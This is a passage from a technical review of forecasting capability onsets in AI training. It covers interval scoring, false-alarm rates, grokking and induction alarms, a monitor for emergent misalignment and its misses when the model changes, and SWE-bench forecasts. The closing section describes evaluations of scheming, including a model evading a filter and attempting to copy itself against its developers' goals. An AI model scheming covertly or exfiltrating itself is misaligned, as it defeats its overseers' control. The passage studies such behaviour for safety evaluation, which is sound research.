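and lower is better. For a 90% interval, each step by which the onset falls outside costs as much as 20 steps of extra width. The formula is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by giving the points that they really think 5% and 95% of onsets would fall below.

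Suppose the alarm in a new run goes off at step 5,500. The table scores three intervals for two possible onsets.

| Interval | Width | Score if onset is at 6,500 | Score if onset is at 6,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay, 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Ratio rule, 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| Past onsets, 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,750 |

In a single run, a miss of 75 steps is enough to move the narrowest interval from first place to last, so the score needs averaging over many runs. In Howe's test, with nine hits out of ten, the narrowest interval's average score is 300 plus twice the size of its one miss in steps. It would beat a 1,750-step interval that never missed, as long as its own miss was under 725 steps.

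When onsets range from a few thousand steps to a hundred thousand, the slowest runs dominate the average interval score. Scoring the logarithm of the step avoids this. If a run ends without an onset, $T$ is unknown. An interval that closed before the run ended missed by at least the distance from its upper end to the end of the run. If the interval extends beyond the end of the run, nobody can compute the score, and the forecaster's stated chance that the onset arrives needs a separate check, such as the Brier score. The interval score also ignores lead time, so an interval issued one step before the onset can score almost perfectly.

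## False alarms and changed training recipes

Coverage tests mostly use runs in which the model gains the capability and is trained much like earlier models. Forecasts are more likely to fail when the model never gains the capability or when the developer changes how it is trained. A forecaster fitted to past runs to avoid false alarms may stop raising alarms when the training changes, while a simple fixed rule based on one signal may keep working but raise too many false alarms.

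### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a developer watches for 100 capabilities during a training run, and 5 of them will appear. An alarm that catches all 5 and has a false-alarm rate of 5% will also go off for about 5 of the 95 that never appear. The developer gets about 10 alarms, and about half of them are false.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the capabilities arrive, and the alarm goes off for a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

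$$P(\text{arrives} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table keeps the 5 arrivals in 100, all caught, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 16% |
| 5% | 5 | 49% |
| 9% | 9 | 63% |
| 50% | 48 | 90% |

Arrivals are usually much more common in experiments than this, which makes the alarm look more reliable. Howe's first experiment on induction heads had thirty runs with an onset and fifteen without. With that mix, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in forty was wrong.

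The false alarm rate also has to be calculated per run, not per test. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of going off wrongly at each checkpoint. If the tests were independent, it would have a 96% chance of going off wrongly at least once during the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be many times 2%.

### How to build a blocked run

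A capability can be missing at the end of a run because training stopped too soon, the network settled on a different solution, or the experimenter made the capability impossible, as in Howe's blocked runs. Howe required at least five runs without an onset in both the fitting set and the test set of every split. An earlier grokking experiment had set its false-alarm limit using only one such run, and the resulting fit was useless.

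Ten of the blocked runs used the same artificial language as the thirty ordinary runs but left out the repeated passages, which removed the training signal. The other five used a model with one layer instead of two.

The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of the fifteen runs. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061, well below the alarm's threshold of 0.10. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form anyway and cause false alarms.

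The head didn't form because, without repetition in the language, a model needed only the current token to predict the next one. In ordinary text, the previous token also helps even when nothing repeats, since "cup of" and "out of" lead to different words. The clean result was therefore partly due to the language.

Howe suggests that large laboratories could build libraries of blocked runs in the same two ways. Removing the training signal is easy for induction, because the experimenter controls the repetition. It would be much harder for a skill such as finding security flaws, which a model might pick up from ordinary programming text. Removing all that text would change the run in so many other ways that it might be too easy to tell apart from a normal one.

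Natural failures, such as the small Pythia models that never learned to copy digits, would be a harder test. Some of them might have succeeded with more training, but they had the same architecture and training text as the models that succeeded.

### A language that set off the alarm every time

Howe next built a language in which previous-token attention is useful on its own. The next token's probabilities depended on the current token and, in a simple way, on the one before it. This took three attempts. One early version was too hard for the models to learn, so forming a previous-token head did not improve their predictions. Another required the models to learn so much else that induction did not appear before training ended.

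In the final version, the previous-token alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. This time Howe had predicted the failure before training the runs. The alarm had correctly detected a previous-token head, but the head served another purpose.

The fix was a combined alarm that goes off only if the previous-token score and an early sign of copying both pass their thresholds at the same test. It produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn induction, the alarms went off in exactly the same order as the onsets, with a median lead of 1,900 steps (range 1,525 to 2,100). Early copying alone was not enough, because it gave a brief false signal in two of those ten runs.

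The lead of 1,900 steps is about twice the original alarm's 975, but this doesn't show that the combined alarm went off earlier relative to the onset. If it went off at the usual 84% of the way there, the onset was at around step 12,000, much later than in the first language.

These numbers also suggest that early copying determined when the combined alarm went off. In the blocked runs, the previous-token score had passed its threshold by step 4,400. If it did so equally early in the other runs, the copying signal came later and triggered the alarm. That is surprising, because in the first language the early rise in copying was unrelated to when the onset came. Which of the two signals predicts the timing of the onset may therefore depend on the text, and Howe tested only two types of language.

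### What zero false alarms in 33 runs can rule out

The combined alarm went off in none of Howe's 33 blocked runs across both types of language. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{33}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is about 9%, so the result is compatible with a rate that high. At that rate, the developer watching 100 capabilities would get more false alarms than correct ones.

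Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299. These runs can be small and use little compute for induction heads, but even a handful might require too much compute for a capability that appears only in large models.

Most of the 33 runs were also easy tests. In 23 of them, even the previous-token alarm alone did not go off, so they cannot be used to judge whether adding the copying condition helped. The other ten used the language designed to cause false alarms, and zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

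### Why a long lead is weak evidence

Many papers on grokking report how long before the jump a signal appears, but don't test the signal on runs that never jump. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows that such a lead can be weak evidence that a signal predicts grokking. Sivasankar trained 180 small transformers on nine arithmetic and algebra tasks, and recorded when many of a network's internal units came to agree on a mathematical pattern. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training examples first, and on average memorisation came further ahead of grokking than the agreement signal did.

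An alarm that goes off when a network has memorised its training set would therefore give earlier warning than Sivasankar's signal. But it would be useless, because networks that never grok also memorise their training sets. Only one of the 180 runs failed to grok, so the experiment could not measure how often either signal gives a false alarm.

The agreement signal also predicted timing poorly, and its rank correlation with the grokking step was only 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the grokking step itself did. Adding the average gap to the signal's step would have been less accurate than using the same predicted step for every run. An earlier version of the paper presented the signal as an early predictor, but Sivasankar withdrew that claim.

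A reported false-alarm count may not measure false alarms. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, which reflects the curvature of the loss. The alarm goes off when this measure exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. On a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs, with a lead of up to 97% of the time to grokking.

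Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, which were trained without the weight decay that encourages grokking, but this means only that none of them grokked. A false alarm would be a control run that set off the alarm, and the paper doesn't include a count of those. Some may have occurred, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the same measure grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, well past the tenfold threshold.

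The alarm also doesn't predict very well when grokking will happen. On a second task, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, the alarm went off at step 200 in three runs with the same settings, but the runs grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu also fits a power law relating the lead (the number of steps between the alarm and grokking) to the grokking step, but when the alarm comes very early, those two numbers are nearly the same, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

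Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report both how early their alarms come and how often they are false. They track the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fit a simple linear model to how these change over a short stretch of training. A poor fit suggests the network is reorganising. Their main alarm goes off when the error of the fit is more than ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive stretches. They tested three versions of the alarm on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

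| Alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Ten times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Twenty times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The alarm with the longest lead went off in nearly every run. Even the middle version would be wrong more than nine times in ten for the developer watching 100 capabilities. The median lead of 1,068 steps is also very uncertain because there were so few runs (95% interval 142 to 2,426).

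When Wang and colleagues applied the same alarm to a different set of seeds, it detected nothing. It also gave no false alarms, because it hardly ever went off. A fixed threshold can therefore fail even when nobody deliberately changes the training.

### A comparison on 466 grokking runs

Howe compared fitted forecasters and fixed rules on 466 grokking runs from earlier papers, in which networks learned either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. The earlier experiments had altered the training in ways that changed when grokking happened by up to a factor of 100. Some held the weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters, at a chosen value. In ordinary runs the weight norm predicts well when grokking will happen, so the runs with a fixed norm test what happens when that signal is no longer reliable.

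A fitted forecaster that combined several signals did well on familiar training. On new seeds, it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. In a further test with predictions fixed in advance, the lead was 18,000 steps on fresh runs, some of which held the norm at a previously unseen value.

Howe then fitted the forecaster to ordinary runs only and tested it on runs with altered training. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the forecaster's lead disappeared. The median lead of an alarm based on the weight norm alone also fell to zero.

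The forecaster had avoided false alarms by using signals such as the norm to identify runs that would not generalise. In the altered runs, the norm stayed at values where ordinary networks never generalise, so the forecaster wrongly predicted that promising runs would not generalise. This failure is dangerous because a developer could easily be reassured by the lack of an alarm.

A single content signal, which measures how much of the structure needed for the solution has formed inside the network, kept a median lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps on the altered runs. But it could not identify runs that would never generalise, so it was prone to false alarms when something else stopped a network with the right structure from generalising.

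To fix this, Howe combined the content signal with a rule about the norm. The alarm goes off only if the structure is forming and the norm is in a range where generalisation is possible. That range came from earlier experiments on the mechanism, not from fitting the forecaster. The rule kept a median lead of 12,400 steps on the altered runs and missed none of them.

This lead was longer than the fitted forecaster's lead of 10,400 steps on familiar training, but the altered runs also took longer to grok. The lead was 53% of the delay in the altered runs, compared with 60% in familiar training. The range was also not fully independent of the test, because the runs came from the same series of papers as the research on the mechanism. A stronger test would apply the rule to a type of alteration that nobody had studied when the range was chosen.

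The modular arithmetic runs were harder to forecast. Some blocked networks had built the complete structure but still could not generalise, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they began to generalise. Any threshold low enough to catch the successful runs also flagged the blocked ones. None of Howe's forecasters could keep false alarms to 5%.

### Thresholds and signals that did not carry over

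Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic runs failed on the digit runs, and vice versa. Similarly, the induction alarm's fixed delay stopped working when the learning rate or batch size changed, although the ratio between alarm and onset times still worked.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, give another example. Their signal $H$ measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions, from 0 for a single direction to 1 for a perfectly even spread. In ten seeds on modular arithmetic, $H$ fell below about 0.61 before every grokking transition, by 1,020 steps on average. To forecast earlier than that, they fitted a curve for the remaining training time,

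$$\Delta T = C_1 (H - H^*)^{\gamma} + C_2,$$

where $H^*$ is the threshold and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. The curve explained 54% of the variation in remaining time. Its forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, but with a 95% interval of 6,000 steps either way. A typical forecast would therefore put grokking anywhere from about 6,400 to 18,400 steps away.

The threshold depends on the task, and was about 0.66 for one that combines permutations. More seriously, the signal also fell in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, but they did not grok. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation in their setting. A signal with a perfect record on one architecture can therefore give false alarms on another.

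Howe also tested a signal that needs no labelled examples and no knowledge of the mechanism, which would make it much easier to apply to new capabilities. In the first validation it had a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the comparison. When Howe repeated the test on new runs with the criteria fixed in advance, the signal gave false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure.

The signal had mostly been detecting the altered training. If the alterations affect when a network groks, a signal that detects them will seem to predict grokking, but it won't help distinguish between two runs with the same alteration. Comparing runs with identical settings, as in Howe's thirty induction runs, removes this problem.

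### A fitted monitor for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that detects emergent misalignment from the internal activity of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

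They first chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they gave the original model instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it, and used the average difference in the model's internal state as the direction for that trait. At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's internal state had moved along each direction since the start.

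Nghiem and colleagues then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They fitted it on four training datasets and tested it on three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Predictions based on the training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints.

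The monitor was excellent at detection but gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the crossing in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after the crossing in 4. The median lead was zero and the average was 0.4 steps. The lack of warning is unsurprising, because the random forest had learned to estimate the current level of misalignment, not a later one. The monitor can save money by showing which checkpoints need a full test.

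The scoring also counts early warnings as mistakes. All five checkpoints scored as false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were the monitor's only advance warnings. The monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe. The per-run false-alarm rate was therefore zero, although zero in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues used something close to blocked runs. They took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, wrote harmless answers to the same questions, and trained separate copies of each model on the two versions. The harmless training also changed the models a lot. In one model, the change was 72% as large as the change from the dangerous training. The monitor still wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, which is good evidence that it detects more than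 how much a model has changed.

The monitor was much less reliable when the training recipe changed. Nghiem and colleagues had developed it with LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning. When they applied it unchanged to full fine-tuning, it missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. Its signal still ranked checkpoints well by danger, so the problem was the threshold set with LoRA.

Moving to a larger model caused a worse failure. On a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, while a linear regression on the same seven measurements missed 34.5%. On the original models, the linear regression had missed 16.6% and done far worse than the random forest. In Howe's grokking runs, the forecaster that best fitted familiar training also deteriorated the most when conditions changed.

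Refitting the random forest on runs of the larger model cut its misses to 16.4%. This requires new fine-tuning runs in which the model becomes dangerous, because the monitor needs examples of what it should detect. Nghiem and colleagues also tested an expanded set of fitting data. Apart from the harmful-advice datasets, only one dataset in it made all four models dangerous, and misses rose to 68% when they removed it. Refitting also didn't help much with models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. A developer can't assume that a monitor will work on an unfamiliar starting model, even after collecting new data.

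### Predicting grokking from early oscillations

Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used much less information to predict whether a network will grok, just the training loss over the first 400 steps. They removed the slow components of the loss curve and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations.

Notsawo and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then mapped early oscillation strength and accuracy after 10,000 steps. Their evidence is that the two maps looked alike. They did not set a threshold for the oscillations, so the method has no measured false-alarm rate. It also doesn't predict a date, so it has no lead time to measure.

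The comparison also doesn't show whether the oscillations help predict grokking beyond what the training settings already reveal. A developer knows the learning rate and weight decay before training starts, and could look up the outcome of the earlier run with the closest settings. Notsawo and colleagues note that a large learning rate can strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking, so raising the learning rate could cause a false alarm. Testing the oscillations on runs that differ only in their random seed would show whether they provide any information about a run beyond its settings.

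Deciding which runs had failed to grok was difficult too. From runs with settings known to work, they fitted a curve for the number of steps a network needs, given the share $r$ of examples it trains on:

$$t(r) = a r^{-\gamma} + b.$$

If a run with other settings had not generalised 1,000 steps after that point, they considered it safe to stop. For modular addition with half of the examples, the published values (with $r$ as a percentage) put that point at about step 1,500, so the run would stop at about step 2,500. Yet one of their own runs, also trained on half of the data, generalised at about step 7,000. The rule would have counted a correct alarm on that run as false.

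### What each approach needs and when it breaks

The lead times in this table come from different experiments, so they don't rank the approaches.

| Approach | What it needs | What it delivered | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted forecaster with several signals | Many finished runs, with and without an onset | 10,400 steps of lead on familiar training | The training changes in a way its data did not cover, and it goes silent |
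| Single content signal | A way to measure the needed structure inside the network | 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the training changed | The structure forms but something else blocks the capability |
| Content signal with a known range for the norm | An understanding of what else generalisation requires | 12,400 steps after the training changed, with no misses | The mechanism is unknown, or the rule leaves out part of it |
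| Previous-token alarm alone | A known precursor | About 15% of the time to the onset as warning | The precursor is useful for another purpose (10 false alarms in 10) |
| Combined alarm | A known precursor and an early sign of the behaviour | 1,900 steps in the harder language, 0 false alarms in 33 | Unknown beyond induction in small models |
| Fitted misalignment monitor | Labelled fine-tuning runs, including dangerous ones | Cheap detection with a median lead of zero | The model, the fine-tuning method or the starting state changes |
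| Early loss oscillations | The training loss for 400 steps | A rough indication of whether a network will grok | The learning rate changes the oscillations without causing grokking |

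## How onset forecasts for real benchmarks have turned out

Only the companies that train the leading models can test them partway through training, so most forecasts for well-known benchmarks extrapolate from a series of released models instead of checkpoints. In the best-documented case, a February 2025 forecast for a programming benchmark was about five points too high for carefully tuned agents and about 22 points too low for simple ones. Attempts to use easier tests to warn of dangerous abilities have been less successful.

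### From checkpoints to released models

For released models, the onset is the date when the best available model first scores above the threshold. The forecaster has far fewer measurements, because only record-setting models show where the frontier is. These models also come from different companies and use different training recipes, so their scores may not follow one curve. In late 2024, for instance, developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and the frontier then rose faster than it had before.

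The testing set-up also changes. An agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and see the results. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of these problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A score can therefore cross a threshold because someone wrote a better scaffold for an existing model, without any further training.

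### Six routes from date or compute to a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods. The project involved Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Two of them fit an S-curve directly from this input $x$ to the benchmark score $y$:

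$$y = \sigma(ax + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

The other four first predict a measure of general ability $z$ and then convert it to a score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f).$$

One measure of ability is a model's chess-style rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

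Substituting the line into the S-curve gives another S-curve in $x$, so the extra step doesn't change the shape of the forecast. Its main advantage is that the line and the S-curve can each be fitted to more data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all models, since the relation between ability and score should be the same for weaker models.

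They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error on frontier models in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
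|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is a poor predictor of capability across all models, because developers keep releasing small, cheap ones. It works better for frontier models, where a later date usually means both more compute and better methods. Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Chatbot Arena rating from release date, then benchmark score from the rating. This method came second, but they chose it because nearly every frontier model has a rating.

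The backtest covered short horizons, with some windows lasting only two months. The forecasts that followed were for eleven months or more ahead, so the backtest gave little evidence of how large their errors would be.

### The forecast for January 2026

For the ordinary set-up, Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models with one simple scaffold. It had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages per problem. For the stronger set-up, they added the best results from public leaderboards. They forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% or 55% of SWE-bench Verified in the ordinary set-up and 85% or 87% in the stronger one. (The paper gives both versions of each figure.)

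Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in the stronger set-up in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). That was still the best score in late February 2026. The forecast was therefore four to six points too high, which is smaller than the typical error in the backtest. It was also only a month or two early, since an S-curve that reaches 87% in January and 90% in March 2026 passes 80.9% in about October 2025.

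The closest match to the ordinary set-up is a comparison by the maintainers of SWE-bench, who run every model in the same minimal loop with only a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported that the best model scored 76.8%, about 22 points above the forecast, and that all the top ten scored at least 70%. The forecast's curve reaches 76.8% in about January 2027, so ordinary agents were roughly a year ahead of it.

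The change in training recipes probably explains much of this. Better tools can't explain it, because the minimal loop has fewer tools than Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold. Nine of the top ten models ran with a high reasoning setting, whereas the ordinary forecast used a set-up without extra reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues had warned about this. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), adds that some of them thought the estimates were too conservative. They were right about ordinary agents, but the January estimate for the stronger set-up was slightly too optimistic.

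The forecast also assumed, in effect, that scaffolds would stay as valuable. The two set-ups were 29 points apart for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the forecasts for January 2026 were 30 to 33 points apart. The actual gap was 4 points, with both scores from Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models seem to do much of the planning and retrying that scaffolds used to organise. Fitting a separate curve to each set-up will miss this change, because neither curve accounts for the cause of the gap.

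### When did agents reach 90%?

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the stronger set-up would score 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The forecast, made 13 months in advance, was about a month early.

Luck played a part, however. The best score stayed at about 81% from November until a single model raised it by 13 points, so every threshold from 82% to 93% has the same onset date. If Pimpale and colleagues had chosen 85% as their threshold, the same curve would have predicted the onset about three months too early.

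The onset date also depends on whether the crossing rule counts limited releases. Pimpale and colleagues date models by their public release, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If only public releases count, the onset came later, but no later than September 1, 2026, when Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Both dates fall inside the interval.

Vals AI got the 97.0% score with the same minimal agent software that gave 76.8% in February, so the result also resolves the forecast for ordinary agents. Pimpale and colleagues had expected those agents to reach 90% in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late.

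One correct forecast isn't enough to show that a 95% interval has the right width, especially as this one covered almost two years. The interval came from refitting the curves to resampled data, which doesn't account for possible changes in training recipes. The same method was used to forecast when models would reach human expert level on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It gave an interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that very few outcomes could contradict it.

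### A crossing that may not mean what it seems

The score in the forecast did cross 90%, but it is less clear whether programming ability rose as much. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned.

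That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were impossible, no agent could score more than about 84%, and the record of 80.9% would have been close to the limit. Six weeks later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed problems.

One possible reason is that models remember the answers. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. A capable model might also guess the missing requirements from the project's conventions. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The episode also shows how hard it is to predict the ceiling of an S-curve. The forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%, and OpenAI's audit made 84% look like a plausible ceiling shortly before the score passed it.

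The measuring set-up can also change after someone makes a forecast. The research institute Epoch AI runs this benchmark itself, and its *SWE-bench Verified* records a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits that raised scores significantly. A forecast based on the old results would have looked too low against the new ones even if models had not improved.

Such effects vary in size between models, so no single correction would remove them. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested models on a harder benchmark of the same kind. The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's own agent software, while the largest gained about 4 points. A forecast for agents therefore needs to specify the scaffold and its limits as well as the threshold.

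### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful to forecasters only for the short period between chance and saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that model $m$ scores

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

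on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Two models can then have comparable capabilities even if they never took the same test, provided other models link their tests.

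The capability of the best models rises in nearly a straight line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. The slope is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

A forecaster can predict an onset by solving the score formula for the capability needed to reach the threshold, then finding when the trend line reaches that capability. With capability rising 0.55 units a year, an error of 0.1 in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves the date by about two months. Difficulty estimates are least certain for new benchmarks on which every model still scores near zero, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. Forecasts for them would then tend to be too late, which is more dangerous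 than being too early when the capability is harmful.

A single number also hides differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the fit overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Ho and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have optimised its models more for code. They say it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores when models specialise like this.

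Ho and colleagues tested the trend by fitting it only to models released before September 2024. They chose that cutoff because it made the test hardest. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, when every new frontier model was a reasoning model. The small error is fairly encouraging, but one year is a short test of a three-year forecast.

They also built an alarm for sudden accelerations. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and goes off if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it went off 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in five contained a doubling and the alarm detected every one, about 60% of its alarms would be false.

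On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which was just too small to trigger the alarm. If the faster rate continues, capability in October 2028 will be about 0.4 units above the line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

### What a given amount of compute makes attainable

Forecasts based on dates assume that companies will keep increasing their spending, but a developer planning one model needs to know what score its own compute can achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from thousands of models that different groups have fine-tuned and adapted after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that 98% of such models stay below. They do this by fitting an S-curve with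 quantile regression, using the pinball loss with $\gamma = 0.98$.

At $10^{24}$ operations of pretraining compute, the limit is 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The curve also shows how much compute it takes for the limit to reach a given threshold. A particular run with that much compute may still score below the threshold, since the limit describes the best 2% of models.

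Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, with three such tests between mid-2024 and March 2025. If the curve were exactly right, 2% of the new models would score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. This is a loose match, because it allows any share from zero to 4%, which is twice the intended share.

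Accounting for compute improved the predictions. On average over all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a limit that stayed constant regardless of compute. These tests covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that the limit was fairly stable over time but not that the curve can be extended to a larger model.

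Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept beating the old limit. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated how the limit depends on model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Anyone who had used the early models to forecast how large a model must be to do competition mathematics would have been badly wrong.

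Models that have had only pretraining already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A pretraining checkpoint that fails a test in either of those areas may therefore still pass after further training.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table lists the forecasts that named a date or a period, including backtests.

| Source | Made | Forecast | Interval | Outcome |
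|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Stronger set-up at 85–87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | – | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Ordinary set-up at 54–55% in January 2026 | – | 76.8% in a similar set-up |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Stronger set-up at 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026, or by September 2026 for public releases |
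| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Ordinary set-up at 90% in January 2028 | – | By September 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | Backtest from September 2024 | Frontier capability stays on its trend for a year | – | Slightly above the trend |
| Ho and colleagues | Late 2025 | Frontier capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 | – | Not yet due |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three backtests, 2024 to 2025 | 2% of the next period's models above the limit | – | Within two points on four of six benchmarks |

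### Easier tests as a warning of scheming

A precursor rule for released models needs an easier test that models pass before they gain the capability of concern. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) evaluates one attempt to build such tests. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. In May 2024, Apollo Research built tests of two abilities that scheming seemed to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself, so the results of the earlier and later tests could be compared.

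In one precursor test, the model has to send an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles that word, so the model must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The easy version explains the filter, while the hard version gives no hint. The scheming tests also have three levels of difficulty. One of these tests measures whether the model will try to copy itself elsewhere after discovering that its goal conflicts with its developers' goals.

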